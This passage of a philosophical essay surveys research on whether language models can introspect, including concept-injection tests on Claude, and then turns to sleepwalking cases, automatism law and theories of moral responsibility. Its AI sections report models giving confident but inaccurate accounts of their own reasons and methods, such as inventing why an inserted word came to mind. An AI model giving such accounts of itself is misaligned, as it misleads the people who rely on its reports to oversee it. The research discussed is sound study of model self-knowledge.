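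When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before it answered, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. This was a single run, but it suggests that the model could get the information by reasoning in steps. Perhaps it could imagine a few choices and work out the weights from those, as a person might discover what she wants in a home by picturing several.

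The delay also didn't appear in Google's Gemma-4 models. In some runs of the larger model, choices and reports improved together. In the other runs where it chose well, the match between its reports and choices stayed at 0.3 or below. So Qwen3 isn't the only model that can choose well without reporting its choices accurately, though the delay may be specific to it.

### Where the preference is stored

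A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from one group of layers after another and found that the model that gave accurate reports relied on layers five or six places earlier than the model that gave inaccurate ones. They suspect that a preference has to be available early enough for the rest of the model to put it into words.

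A 14-billion-parameter model reported its own choices poorly when all 40 of its layers were trained. It reported them much better when only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers were trained, and training only later layers never had this effect. So two models can choose equally well but differ in what they can report, because different layers hold the preference.

They then asked whether the same parts of a model produce its choices and its reports. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, each pair on a single new character, with one add-on applied to the model from step 1,000 and the other to the model from step 3,000. All 64 models chose well, but only those built on the later model reported well. The researchers gradually increased the strength of each add-on and calculated how much each part of it contributed to choices and to reports.

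They compared the contributions to choices with the contributions to reports, using a similarity measure that is 1 if the two sets have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose three parts contribute 3, 1 and 0 to choices. If they contribute 6, 2 and 0 to reports, the similarity is 1. If they contribute 0, 1 and 3, it is 0.1. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

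These figures come from an approximation, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. In the accurate reporters, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to reproduce a given share of the add-on's effect. This is good evidence that, on average, the accurate reports shared more of their causes with the choices.

It is much weaker evidence about any particular model, because the scores varied widely and the two groups overlapped. A model with a low score might still report its weights correctly through a process unrelated to how it chooses. All the accurate reporters were also built on the later model, so some of the difference could come from that model rather than from accuracy. Among characters within the model from step 1,000, similarity and accuracy were only weakly correlated, at about 0.20.

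### Correct reports with the wrong cause

In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) warn that when an experimenter changes a model's internal state, the change could make the model's report accurate without the report depending on that state. Similarly, a gardener who tells people what his greenhouse thermometer reads by looking at the calendar is usually about right, but he would give the same answer if someone put the thermometer in ice.

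In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report how active one of their own artificial neurons was while they read a text. The reports matched the neuron's natural activity well. The researchers then replaced that activity with a value they chose. For neurons in the later layers, the reports mostly did not reflect the change and were no more accurate than chance. The models had evidently learned to predict the neuron's activity from other things that usually went with it.

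Including replaced values in the training made the reports follow the replacements much more closely, without making them less accurate about natural activity. But the ability to report didn't carry over to neurons or layers left out of the training.

The activity of one neuron is very different from a preference, and Siyuan Song and colleagues remark in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that a shortcut to a single neuron's value wouldn't intuitively count as introspection. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the improvement that Plunkett and colleagues achieved by training models on correct reports, because rewarding a model for being right doesn't guarantee that its report depends on what it is reporting.

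### Injected concepts

Morris and Plunkett thought only one existing experiment effectively ruled out this problem. It is reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which first appeared in 2025. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recorded the internal activity of the company's Claude models when they were about to talk about a word such as "bread". He subtracted their average activity for other words and treated what was left as the model's representation of bread. He could then add this pattern to a model's activity while asking it whether it detected an injected thought.

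At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials, though some unreleased versions did. With that many trials, the released models' false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Injecting concepts also didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree as the explanation.

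Most trials failed, and in some of them the injected concept affected what the model wrote but not what it reported about itself. After Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, for example, the model once answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Maier's participants likewise used his hint to solve the cord problem and then denied that it had helped.

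*Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that injecting a concept always makes the model's state unusual, so a model that succeeds on the test may only be detecting that something is odd. To check for this, the researchers added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in writing that it was obsessed with a concept. They couldn't get access to the version of Claude that Lindsey had used, but two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, gave results like his on the original test. Both often described the written instruction as an injection. Even when the models were allowed to answer that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

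That leaves it unclear whether Claude would make the same mistake. The mistake also doesn't show that these models have no access to their own states, because one can be aware of a state without knowing where it came from. Someone who feels agitated, for example, may not know whether the cause is coffee or a letter she has just read. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to the models, concluding that they process information about their internal states and regulate whether to report it before they answer.

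### Owning a word one did not choose

An injected concept isn't a reason for a choice, but another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the manager's case. He asked Claude for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, then put the unrelated word "bread" in its answer himself. When he asked whether it had meant to say "bread", Claude normally said it was an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to say it had meant it, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept afterwards didn't have this effect.

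As in Wegner and Wheatley's cursor experiment, an earlier thought of the right kind made an outside event seem like one's own doing.

Claude's report in this experiment depended on an earlier internal state but was false, because Lindsey supplied the word, whereas the reports in the experiment on neurons were accurate but didn't depend on the state they described. A report of a reason is reliable only if it depends on whatever produced the choice, so showing that it responds to something inside the model isn't enough.

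### Models compared with outside observers

Other experiments test whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. In 2024 Felix Binder and his colleagues trained models to predict their own answers and found that each model predicted itself better than other models could. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald questioned this kind of evidence the following year. They tested models' judgements about language and found that a model's advantage in predicting itself came largely from the fact that similar models predict each other well, since a model is more similar to itself than to any other. In the same way, an identical twin might predict a woman's choices better than a stranger could, without access to her mind.

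Song and colleagues got another negative result, this time about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Other researchers had reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Song and colleagues showed that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence, not the actual setting. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could work out the temperature just as well. People choosing between homes, by contrast, did better than the paid observers.

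Song and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, under which a model introspects only if it reaches the answer more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, are more positive. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

1. The model predicts a particular word, such as the fifth, in an answer it has yet to write.
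2. It predicts how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after thinking it through, but without doing the thinking.
3. It works out which of five similar questions led to an answer it gave.
4. It writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model guesses the word.

On average, models predicted their own behavior more accurately than other models predicted it, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.021). On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were, so it was not just reporting its immediate answers as predictions.

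These tasks mostly test whether a model knows what it will do, rather than why. A model that correctly predicts it will report a friend's crime may still be wrong about what led it to that choice. Similarity could also explain part of the advantage, as it did with judgements about language.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work, concludes that models can have privileged access for some tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably. That seems fair, though the evidence is quickly becoming outdated. Lindsey's best results came from models released in 2025, and similar tests on models released since mid-2026 are hard to find. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models he tested and did best, but among the others, success wasn't closely related to capability. It would be risky to predict from his 20% figure how a newer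 model would do.

### The textbook account of an addition

A model can also be right about what it is doing and why but wrong about how. In 2025, Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the answer, while another calculated that its last digit was 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

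The model had presumably learned to add by practising on sums and to explain addition from people's explanations. Nothing in that training required its explanations to match its method. Nisbett and Wilson's theory of human explanations fits this case well. The model gave a plausible account of how someone might add two numbers, which would have been correct if the model had added the way a schoolchild does.

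The model's report was wrong only about the process. It was correct that the model was adding, and about which numbers. Unless acting on a goal requires access to the process, the mistake is no reason to deny that the model was trying to find the sum.

### Steady choice without an accurate report

The Qwen3 model at step 1,000 is a better counterexample than the addition case, because it chose consistently by preferences that it had learned but couldn't state accurately when asked for an immediate answer. So a system can have a stable preference that guides its choices without being able to report it. When the model's reports later improved, its choices improved only slightly, so they can't have depended on accurate reporting.

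This refutes the claim that steadily choosing by a preference requires access to that preference on each occasion. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a chooser must be capable of access to some of its preferences, since the same model could report some characters' weights and reported them all fairly well after reasoning in writing. The smallest model is a better candidate for a counterexample to the weaker claim, because it also learned to choose well but showed no sign of accurate reporting before or after such reasoning. But it may have been too weak to answer the question properly, as a small child might be.

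Choosing consistently is also not enough to count as acting on a goal. The manager rewrites her adverts when young people don't apply, but the models could only answer "A" or "B", so they never had to find a new means to an end. A better test would be to ask a model to buy Thor a refrigerator, let it discover that the first shop sells only quiet ones, and see whether it looks elsewhere. Experimenters could then tell it that Thor now wants a quiet kitchen and check whether it stops looking elsewhere. If it passed while still misreporting Thor's weights, it would be much more like the manager.

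### Whose preference the model acts on

The manager's preference for the young is her own, but the models were told to make hypothetical decisions on behalf of various people and characters. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't want Duncan dead, however convincing his performance. So it is doubtful that a model that picks a loud refrigerator when deciding as Thor has a goal of getting loud refrigerators.

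A personal shopper may be a better comparison than an actor. If she knows that a client likes loud refrigerators, she will buy him one, and change shops if she has to. She is acting on a goal, which is to get what her client would like, regardless of her own taste. If the model has a goal in these experiments, the most natural candidate is likewise to choose as the character would. That goal stays the same when the instructions replace Thor with Macbeth, even though the weights change completely.

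Dennett's intentional stance supports this reading. To predict the model's choices, we need to know which character it is playing and what that character's weights are. Saying instead that the model itself wants loud refrigerators whenever someone mentions Thor and high ceilings whenever someone mentions Macbeth would be a clumsier description of the same pattern. Plunkett and colleagues also treat the preferences they hadn't trained as the models' beliefs about what the characters would like.

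What a model does in character may still express a goal of its own. Lindsey describes the Assistant, which people talk to when they use Claude, as another character whose words the model produces. If playing a character ruled out having goals, the Assistant couldn't have any either. Someone could accept that, but the Assistant and Thor differ in ways that seem relevant. The Assistant is there by default across very different tasks, and Lindsey notes that it is fairly good at steering away from words that don't fit it. Thor appears only when the instructions name him, and only to choose refrigerators. On Velleman's view, a character can become real by guiding what the system does, and the Assistant guides far more of that than Thor does.

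Whether a preference belongs to the model therefore probably depends on how widely it operates and how well it survives a change of instructions. Researchers could test this by asking the trained models to choose for themselves, or for a character they had never met, and seeing whether Thor's liking for noise affected their choices. They could also test the preference against a conflicting request from the user, such as one for a quiet refrigerator. If the preference disappeared when nobody mentioned Thor, it would be hard to count as the model's own.

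When the researchers ask a model playing Thor how heavily it weighted noise, its report may be about Thor rather than itself. It can answer correctly by knowing something about Thor, just as the shopper can describe her client's taste without examining her own mind, so an accurate answer is weak evidence of introspection. The inaccurate answers at step 1,000 are easier to interpret. The model reliably chose as Thor would but described his preferences wrongly, like a shopper who buys what her client wants but misdescribes his taste.

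## How courts and ordinary people judge unaware agents

When a person hurts someone without knowing what he is doing, or why, a court may have to decide whether to convict him. Researchers have also asked members of the public to judge such people. These judgments show what kinds of unawareness people are prepared to excuse, but they don't establish whether unaware people are agents or deserve blame.

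### Kenneth Parks

In the early hours of 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, drove 23 km to his wife's parents' home. He strangled his father-in-law unconscious and killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife. Then he drove to a police station and said he had just killed two people. His defence was that he had been sleepwalking.

*Homicidal Somnambulism* (Broughton, Billings and colleagues, 1994) describes that night and what led up to it. Parks had lost heavily on horse races and stolen from his employer, who found out in March and fired him. He planned to tell his parents-in-law that Sunday about his gambling. He didn't sleep on Friday night, played rugby on Saturday and fell asleep on the couch at about 1:30 on Sunday morning. The next thing he remembered was his mother-in-law's frightened face. By then he had put on his shoes and jacket, left home without locking the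 door, which was unlike him, and driven a route with up to three traffic lights. He had severed tendons in both hands, but he recalled no pain until he had been at the police station for several minutes.

He had no apparent motive. His parents-in-law had supported him through his troubles, and his mother-in-law called him her "gentle giant". Doctors found no sign of epilepsy, psychosis or recent drug use. They learned that he had occasionally walked in his sleep since childhood, and that one of his brothers had once caught him by the leg as he was about to go out of a window. Several of his relatives had similar sleep problems.

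Eight months after the killing, the sleep specialist Roger Broughton recorded Parks's sleep on two nights in the detention centre. People normally wake directly from deep sleep no more than three times a night. Parks did so five times on the first night and eight on the second, although the researchers deliberately woke him for two of those eight. Sleepwalkers often show this pattern, so the recordings suggest that Parks was prone to sleepwalking, but they can't show that he was asleep on 24 May.

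Broughton and colleagues accept that formal proof is impossible in a case like this. They were sceptical at first and tried to lead Parks into contradicting himself, but failed. Their report isn't independent, because its authors include two of Parks's lawyers and all five experts who testified for him.

### The acquittal

The jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the judge then acquitted him of attempted murder. The prosecution appealed twice and lost both times, the second time at the Supreme Court of Canada (*R. v. Parks*, 1992).

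Parks's defence was automatism. The English judge Lord Denning had defined an involuntary act as one done by the muscles without any control by the mind, such as a spasm, or one done by a person who is not conscious of what he is doing, such as while sleepwalking. Parks denied that he had acted voluntarily, which the prosecution has to prove before anyone can be guilty. By contrast, someone who commits a crime under threat admits that she acted and asks the court to excuse her.

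The defence experts all said that a sleepwalker can't think, reflect or act voluntarily. The neurologist Frank Ervin testified that the cortex, which controls thinking and voluntary movement, is effectively in a coma during deep sleep, while older parts of the brain keep moving the body more or less by reflex. The prosecution had its own experts in court but didn't call them. Ervin's account now looks too simple. In 2009 Michele Terzaghi and his colleagues recorded from inside one patient's brain during a confused awakening from deep sleep, and found that motor areas of the cortex were awake while other areas were still asleep.

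The dispute in the final appeal was about whether sleepwalking is a "disease of the mind". If it was, Parks would have been not guilty by reason of insanity, and the authorities could have detained him. Justice La Forest considered two tests. One treats a condition as a disease of the mind if it is likely to make the person dangerous again, and the experts thought there was almost no chance of that. The other depends on whether the cause lies within the person or outside him, as with a blow to the head. La Forest thought this distinction was blurred for a sleeper, who can't consciously resist the effects of stress and exhaustion. Since neither test settled the matter and the burden was on the prosecution, he upheld the acquittal. All the judges agreed with that result, though two wanted the trial judge to consider imposing conditions on Parks, such as regular reports to a sleep specialist.

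The judges added that sleepwalking might count as a disease of the mind in another case, on different evidence. Spitz and Grant (1993), in *R. v. Parks*, complained that the judgments had not satisfactorily clarified the test. Later courts have been less generous to defendants. Parks's jury had to acquit him if it had a reasonable doubt that he had acted voluntarily, but since the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Stone (B.T.)* (1999), defendants who plead automatism in Canada have had to prove that their actions were probably involuntary.

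In *R. v. Luedecke (J.)* (2008), the Ontario Court of Appeal overturned the acquittal of a man who said he was asleep when he had sex with a woman without her consent. Law Times quotes the judges' view that, on the same evidence, the only reasonable verdict would be that he was not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. New Zealand's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in April 2025 about Damin Cook, who also said he had been asleep during a sexual offence. According to RNZ (2025), the trial judge had required Cook to prove insanity, and the jury didn't accept that defence.

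None of these courts held that someone who is really asleep is guilty. They disagreed about whether he should go free unconditionally, and that depends on public safety as well as on whether he acted.

Courts have sometimes excused people who caused their own lack of awareness. In *R. v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittals of a man who had become violent after voluntarily taking drugs. Within weeks, the Canadian parliament changed the law so that courts could convict people who had negligently got into such a state. Someone can therefore be to blame for an earlier decision even if he is unaware of what he does later.

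### Whether Parks was acting on a goal

Parks's acquittal doesn't settle whether he was acting on a goal. He reached a particular house on the other side of town, which seems more like pursuing a goal than being passively pulled, as iron filings are by a magnet. Broughton and colleagues think he went there because the next day's visit was on his mind. They suspect he became violent because someone got in his way, but they have no evidence for this.

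On the other hand, they describe sleepwalking as largely preprogrammed behaviour that is hard to interrupt. According to Caruso's *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015), the philosopher Neil Levy similarly attributes it to well-practised "action scripts", such as the one for changing gear. A closed road would have been a good test of whether Parks was following a routine. If he had found another way to the house, he would have been changing his means to suit his end, whereas driving into the barrier would be better explained by a routine.

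Rosenthal can accept Parks's acquittal. He thinks people can act intentionally on volitions they are unaware of, but the experts testified that Parks had no volition at all. If researchers discovered that sleepwalkers make decisions that guide what they do, Rosenthal would have to say that Parks might have killed intentionally. Lord Denning's definition would still excuse Parks, because he wasn't conscious of what he was doing.

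### The anarchic hand and the absent-minded driver

An anarchic hand also makes movements that look goal-directed. JC's right hand followed a pen without his knowledge, and other patients find one hand undoing the buttons that the other has just fastened. They disown these movements, and some hold the hand down. We might predict the hand's movements quite well by taking Dennett's intentional stance and supposing that it wanted the pen, but that wouldn't make getting the pen one of JC's goals.

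Unlike Parks, a patient with an anarchic hand is awake and may watch everything the hand does. We would still hesitate to blame him if it knocked over someone's drink, because he couldn't control it. Parks lacked both control and awareness, so his acquittal doesn't show that lack of awareness alone would have been enough to acquit him.

Courts are much stricter with drivers who stop paying attention. In an English case from the early 1990s, a lorry driver drifted onto the hard shoulder of a motorway and hit a stationary vehicle, killing two people. An expert said that long, monotonous roads can put drivers into a state of "driving without awareness". The jury acquitted the driver, but the Court of Appeal later ruled that this state can't amount to automatism. The defence requires a total loss of voluntary control, and a driver in this state is still steering.

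Parks steered too, for 23 km, so the ability to steer can't be the whole difference between him and an absent-minded driver. An absent-minded driver has chosen to drive, is awake, and will usually start paying attention again if something unexpected happens. According to the experts, Parks could do nothing to stop himself. The lorry driver's case would be different if he had fallen asleep, although a court could then ask why he hadn't pulled over when he began to feel tired.

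### Not knowing one's motive

The manager who favours younger candidates cannot plead automatism. She is awake when she rejects Ruth, knows that she is rejecting her and could choose not to, even though she doesn't know why she prefers Ben.

Criminal law generally distinguishes what someone intends to do from her motive for doing it, and a motive is rarely a defence. Suppose the man at the pump believes that he is poisoning the household for world peace, when he is really acting on a grudge. He is guilty of murder either way, because he knows that he is poisoning people and means to kill them. His mistake about his motive might perhaps affect the sentence he receives, or how we judge his character.

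In discrimination cases, courts consider why someone made a decision, but a person can break the law without knowing their own reasons. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the case of Mr Nagarajan, who had failed to get a job with London Regional Transport after bringing complaints of race discrimination against it. A tribunal found that the complaints had influenced his interviewers, "consciously or subconsciously", and the House of Lords held that this was enough to break the law. Lord Nicholls said that people need protection from prejudice that others don't recognise in themselves as much as from deliberate discrimination.

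If a court treated Ruth's case the same way, the manager's sincerity wouldn't excuse her employer from paying compensation. But Ruth has lost a job for a bad reason whether or not the manager deserves blame, so the law may be right to compensate her.

### The man who punched Larry

Unlike courts, survey respondents don't have to consider precedent or public safety when they give their opinion. In *Consciousness, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Shepherd asked people about Jim, who loses $100 to Larry at darts and punches him in the nose.

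In the first study, 166 people read that Jim has no conscious vision on his right side, although he can correctly "guess" what is there. Larry creeps up on either his left side or his right. In the second study, 144 other people read that Jim has no conscious control over his left hand, which sometimes unbuttons his shirt while his right hand is buttoning it. Jim hits Larry with either his left hand or his right.

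Shepherd also varied Jim's character. In some versions he has "KILL" tattooed on his fist and brags about the fights he starts. In others he gives much of his income to pacifist organisations. Respondents rated how far they agreed that Jim had punched Larry of his own free will, with 1 for the strongest disagreement and 6 for the strongest agreement:

| How Jim hits Larry | Violent Jim | Peaceful Jim |
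|---|---|---|
| He consciously sees him | 5.64 | 5.06 |
| He doesn't consciously see him | 4.17 | 4.21 |
| With the hand he controls | 5.80 | 5.37 |
| With the hand he doesn't control | 2.91 | 2.14 |

Even when Jim couldn't consciously see Larry, most people leaned towards saying that he had acted freely. One reason is that 40 of the 99 people who read this version thought Jim was aware that he was punching Larry. The other 59 gave an average rating of 3.85, only slightly above the midpoint of 3.5. Yet 21 of them agreed that Jim had *decided* to punch Larry. So unless they were answering carelessly, some people seem willing to accept, as Rosenthal does, that someone can decide to do something without being aware of doing it.

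In the second study, moving the punch from Jim's right hand to his left lowered the average rating by about 3.1 points, roughly five times the drop of about 0.6 from making Jim peaceful. But the left-hand version takes away Jim's control and not necessarily his awareness, since he could have watched his hand hit Larry. Shepherd also concedes that some people may have thought the hand, not Jim, punched Larry.

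When the uncontrolled hand threw the punch, people tended to agree that violent Jim deserved blame (4.23) but not that peaceful Jim did (3.20). Shepherd suggests that their desire to blame the violent man biased their judgement. I expect a court would be wary of the same evidence for a different reason, which is that a violent past could make us doubt that the hand was really out of control, just as Parks's affection for his parents-in-law made his story more believable. But Shepherd's respondents had been told that Jim couldn't control his left hand, so they didn't need his character to decide that.

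### A machine that returns a wallet

In Shepherd's third study, 179 people read about Sal, a machine that looks, talks and acts just like a human. Sal sees that a man has left his wallet on a café table, and either returns it or steals it. In one version, machines like Sal feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. In the other, they do none of these things but behave in exactly the same way.

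People tended to agree that the conscious Sal acted of his own free will (4.98) and to disagree that the non-conscious Sal did (2.97). Their answers about moral responsibility and about whether Sal had decided what to do followed the same pattern. Whether he returned the wallet or stole it made no significant difference.

This doesn't show that people require introspective access. The unconscious Sal lacks both feelings and conscious deliberation, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Neither version mentions whether Sal knows why he took the wallet. A conscious Sal might believe he was returning it out of kindness when he really wanted a reward, and nobody asked respondents about that. More than a quarter of those who read about the unconscious Sal also didn't think it made sense for something without consciousness to behave just like a human, so they may have had trouble accepting the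 story's premise.

Shepherd thinks philosophers may depart from popular opinion about what free will or responsibility requires, but should be able to justify doing so. His results therefore challenge theories that give consciousness no role, but don't refute them.

### Managers with a bias they can't see

None of Shepherd's stories is about someone who knows what he is doing but not why. A 2010 study by Daryl Cameron, Keith Payne and Joshua Knobe comes closer. They described a white manager who believes in treating everyone equally but sometimes unfairly denies promotions to Black employees. In one version, he has an unconscious dislike of Black people. In another, he is aware of his bias but finds it hard to control. People held him less responsible when the bias was unconscious.

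This suggests that people make some allowance for someone who doesn't know his own reason. But a manager who knows about his bias also has a way to control its effects, such as asking a colleague to remove the names from applications, even if he can't get rid of the feeling. Respondents may have blamed the aware manager more because he could have taken precautions and didn't.

The same thought could make us less lenient towards a manager who is unaware but had every opportunity to find out. The manager who favours the young has never looked at the two hundred decisions she has on file. It would be useful to know whether people told this would still make allowances for her.

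Courts and survey respondents both excuse people who can't control what their bodies do, and both also seem to treat lack of awareness as relevant. They differ more over motives, since courts rarely accept ignorance of one's own motive as a defence, while the people in Cameron's study counted it in the manager's favour. Courts therefore excuse people more for being unaware of an act than for being unaware of their reason for it. It isn't established that ordinary people do the same, because the surveys used different stories, harms and questions. A better test would compare a manager who rejects older applicants by email while sleepwalking with one who rejects them while awake and is wrong about why.

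## Whether responsibility requires awareness

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy defends the view that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she is conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. He calls this the consciousness thesis. On this view, the manager doesn't deserve blame for favouring the young, because she is unaware of what makes her choice wrong.

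Levy doesn't claim that this awareness is enough for responsibility. As Caruso explains, Levy argued in an earlier book that luck prevents anyone from deserving praise or blame. He defends the consciousness thesis partly because he expects people to accept it more easily than the claim about luck, and he hopes that they will then blame fewer people unjustly.

### What one has to be aware of

Levy argues that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of what makes it good or bad. They don't have to be conscious of every mental state that shapes their behaviour, he says, because then nobody would be responsible for anything. For example, a man who pumps poisoned water into a house has to be aware that it will poison the household, but he doesn't need to know that he thought of poison because of a film he saw last week.

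The thesis that responsibility requires awareness applies to the facts as the agent believes them to be. It doesn't excuse someone who stirs sugar into a rival's tea thinking it is arsenic, because she is aware of what she takes to be an excellent reason not to do it.

In Levy's sense, a person is conscious of a fact only if she can easily recall it from ordinary cues, without a leading question, and it is affecting what she thinks or does at the time. This is close to Ned Block's access consciousness and doesn't require any particular feeling. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, discuss Levy's example of a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she picks the necklace that her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date is guiding her choice, but she has walked past her wedding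 photos all week without remembering, so she can't recall it easily. Levy concludes that her choice of necklace doesn't show that she is responsible for forgetting.

The thesis that responsibility requires awareness doesn't require introspective access to a decision. "This water is poisoned" is a fact about water. The manager's case is slightly different, because her choice is wrong on account of her reason for it, which was that Ben is young. She would have to know that this was her reason to be responsible for favouring him on those grounds. But she could learn it from her hiring record, without access to the process behind her choice.

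### Checking a choice against one's values

Levy relies on the global workspace theory of consciousness. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once, including those for planning, memory and speech. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Only conscious information reaches all the systems that hold a person's beliefs, values and goals.
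2. So only conscious information can be checked against the whole range of her attitudes.
3. If she can't check what makes an act wrong against her attitudes, its wrongness doesn't express who she is.
4. She also can't control that aspect of the act in the way that responsibility requires.
5. So she isn't responsible for it, whether responsibility depends on self-expression or on control.

The third step concerns theories that hold people responsible for acts that express their real selves. Levy thinks a person's real self consists of all her attitudes taken together, so an attitude she has never compared with the rest can't represent her.

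Levy applies this to an experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, who asked people to rate a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise but had little education, and the other was well educated but not streetwise. People said the job called for a streetwise chief when the man was streetwise, but gave more weight to education when he was the educated one. Levy argues that they consciously assessed a sensible-sounding criterion, such as "a police chief has to know the streets", and found nothing wrong with it, but never assessed their preference for a man. He says that if they would have rejected that preference on noticing it, the sexism in their decision didn't express their outlook. The manager likewise assesses "we need experience" and finds nothing wrong with it.

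The fourth step draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of control. They hold that someone controls an act if the process behind it regularly recognises reasons to do otherwise, including moral reasons, and would act on some of them. Levy argues that a sleepwalker such as Kenneth Parks lacks this control, however complicated his behaviour, because the routines guiding sleepwalkers respond only to a narrow range of cues. In another case he cites, a woman who had taken a sleeping pill got up, logged on and sent three emails inviting friends for dinner and drinks. She could find the "send" button, but she might not have noticed if she was inviting two people who had just divorced each other.

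The manager is much more flexible than the sleepwalker, as her changing adverts show. Levy could reply that the manager is conscious of the adverts and the applicants, which is all she needs to adjust. She still can't ask whether favouring the young is fair. So she can be flexible enough to act on a goal and still lack the control that Levy requires for responsibility.

Someone could accept that and still doubt that the checking has to be conscious. Timmerman and Clancy (2015), in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, suggest that it may be enough that a person *could* bring an attitude to mind. They argue that a man who cared enough about equality would examine his sexist attitudes and change them, so his failure to do so may show that he implicitly approves of them. This argument underestimates how hard a bias can be to notice. A man can care a great deal about equality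 and see no reason to examine himself, because he is already sure that he treats everyone equally.

Timmerman and Clancy make a better objection to another of Levy's claims, that unconscious attitudes usually have too little moral content to reflect badly on anyone. Associating men with careers, for example, could just be a belief about statistics. They reply by describing a man who always pursues his own interests and ignores everyone else's, but is too unreflective to notice. The attitude behind his behaviour seems selfish whether or not he is aware of it.

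### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn can hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, to men who are hunting for him. Huck believes he ought to do it, but he can't bring himself to. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2002) that Huck deserves praise. As she reads the story, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this stops him. He is responding to what makes it right to protect Jim, although he thinks he is doing wrong.

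King and Carruthers believe that Levy has to deny that Huck is responsible for doing the right thing, but that isn't obvious. Huck knows that he is saving Jim from capture and that Jim trusts him, and these facts help to make his act right. His mistake is about what morality requires. Levy does say that people must be aware of the relevant facts under an appropriate description. Huck meets this condition if "I'm protecting Jim" is an appropriate description, but not if he has to think of Jim as someone with a right to be free.

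Refuting Levy would be easier with a version of the story in which Huck isn't aware of anything that counts in favour of what he does. Suppose his sympathy for Jim makes him lose his voice when the men question him, and he blames a cold. Then he clearly fails Levy's test, but it is also much less clear that he deserves praise.

Arpaly's approach works for blame too. A man may give a colleague harsh feedback out of envy while believing he is only being honest. King and Carruthers point out that other people often see through such a man and hold him responsible, and that he may feel guilty when he realises what his motive was. Levy could say that the man's guilt is a sign that he now rejects the motive, and that he didn't deserve blame while he was unaware of it. But the man seems to feel guilty about what he did before he recognised his motive.

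### Forgetting a birthday

In *Responsibility for attitudes* (2005), Angela Smith considers someone who forgets a close friend's birthday. This person didn't choose to forget and wasn't aware of forgetting, but she will probably think she owes her friend an apology. Smith argues that we are responsible for what reflects our judgements about what matters, whether or not we chose it. The forgetting may reflect such a judgement, since she might have remembered if the friend had mattered more to her.

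People also forget things for reasons that have nothing to do with how much they care, such as a concussion. Smith can excuse them, since their forgetting doesn't reflect a judgement, but she still has to explain how forgetting could ever reflect one. King and Carruthers think that memories compete for attention, and that the outcome depends partly on the person's goals and values. They compare this to a noisy party, where a person may suddenly hear her own name in a conversation she wasn't following. Some part of her mind must have been monitoring that conversation and treated her name as important enough to interrupt her.

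On this account, the woman who forgot her anniversary may have unconsciously thought of the date each time she passed the wedding photos. The thought never became conscious because something else seemed more important. Her husband should probably be understanding if that was a crisis at work, but he has more reason to complain if it was her fantasy football team.

If King and Carruthers are right, people check some unconscious information against what they care about. Levy can reply that this check covers only some of a person's attitudes. King and Carruthers accept that conscious reflection usually brings in more of them, but they think this affects only how much blame someone deserves. For example, they blame a hurried interviewer who turns down a Black candidate because he "doesn't feel right", though less than one who reflects and decides that he doesn't want Black people in his company.

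Their account has disturbing consequences for parents who leave a child in a hot car. If a father's knowledge that the child was still in the car became active but lost out to his worry about a meeting, King and Carruthers think he may have failed to show proper concern at that moment, however much he loves the child. If the knowledge never became active, his forgetting doesn't reflect a judgement about the child's importance. Both fathers would say that they forgot, and King and Carruthers admit that we usually lack the evidence to tell them apart.

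### The dog in the van

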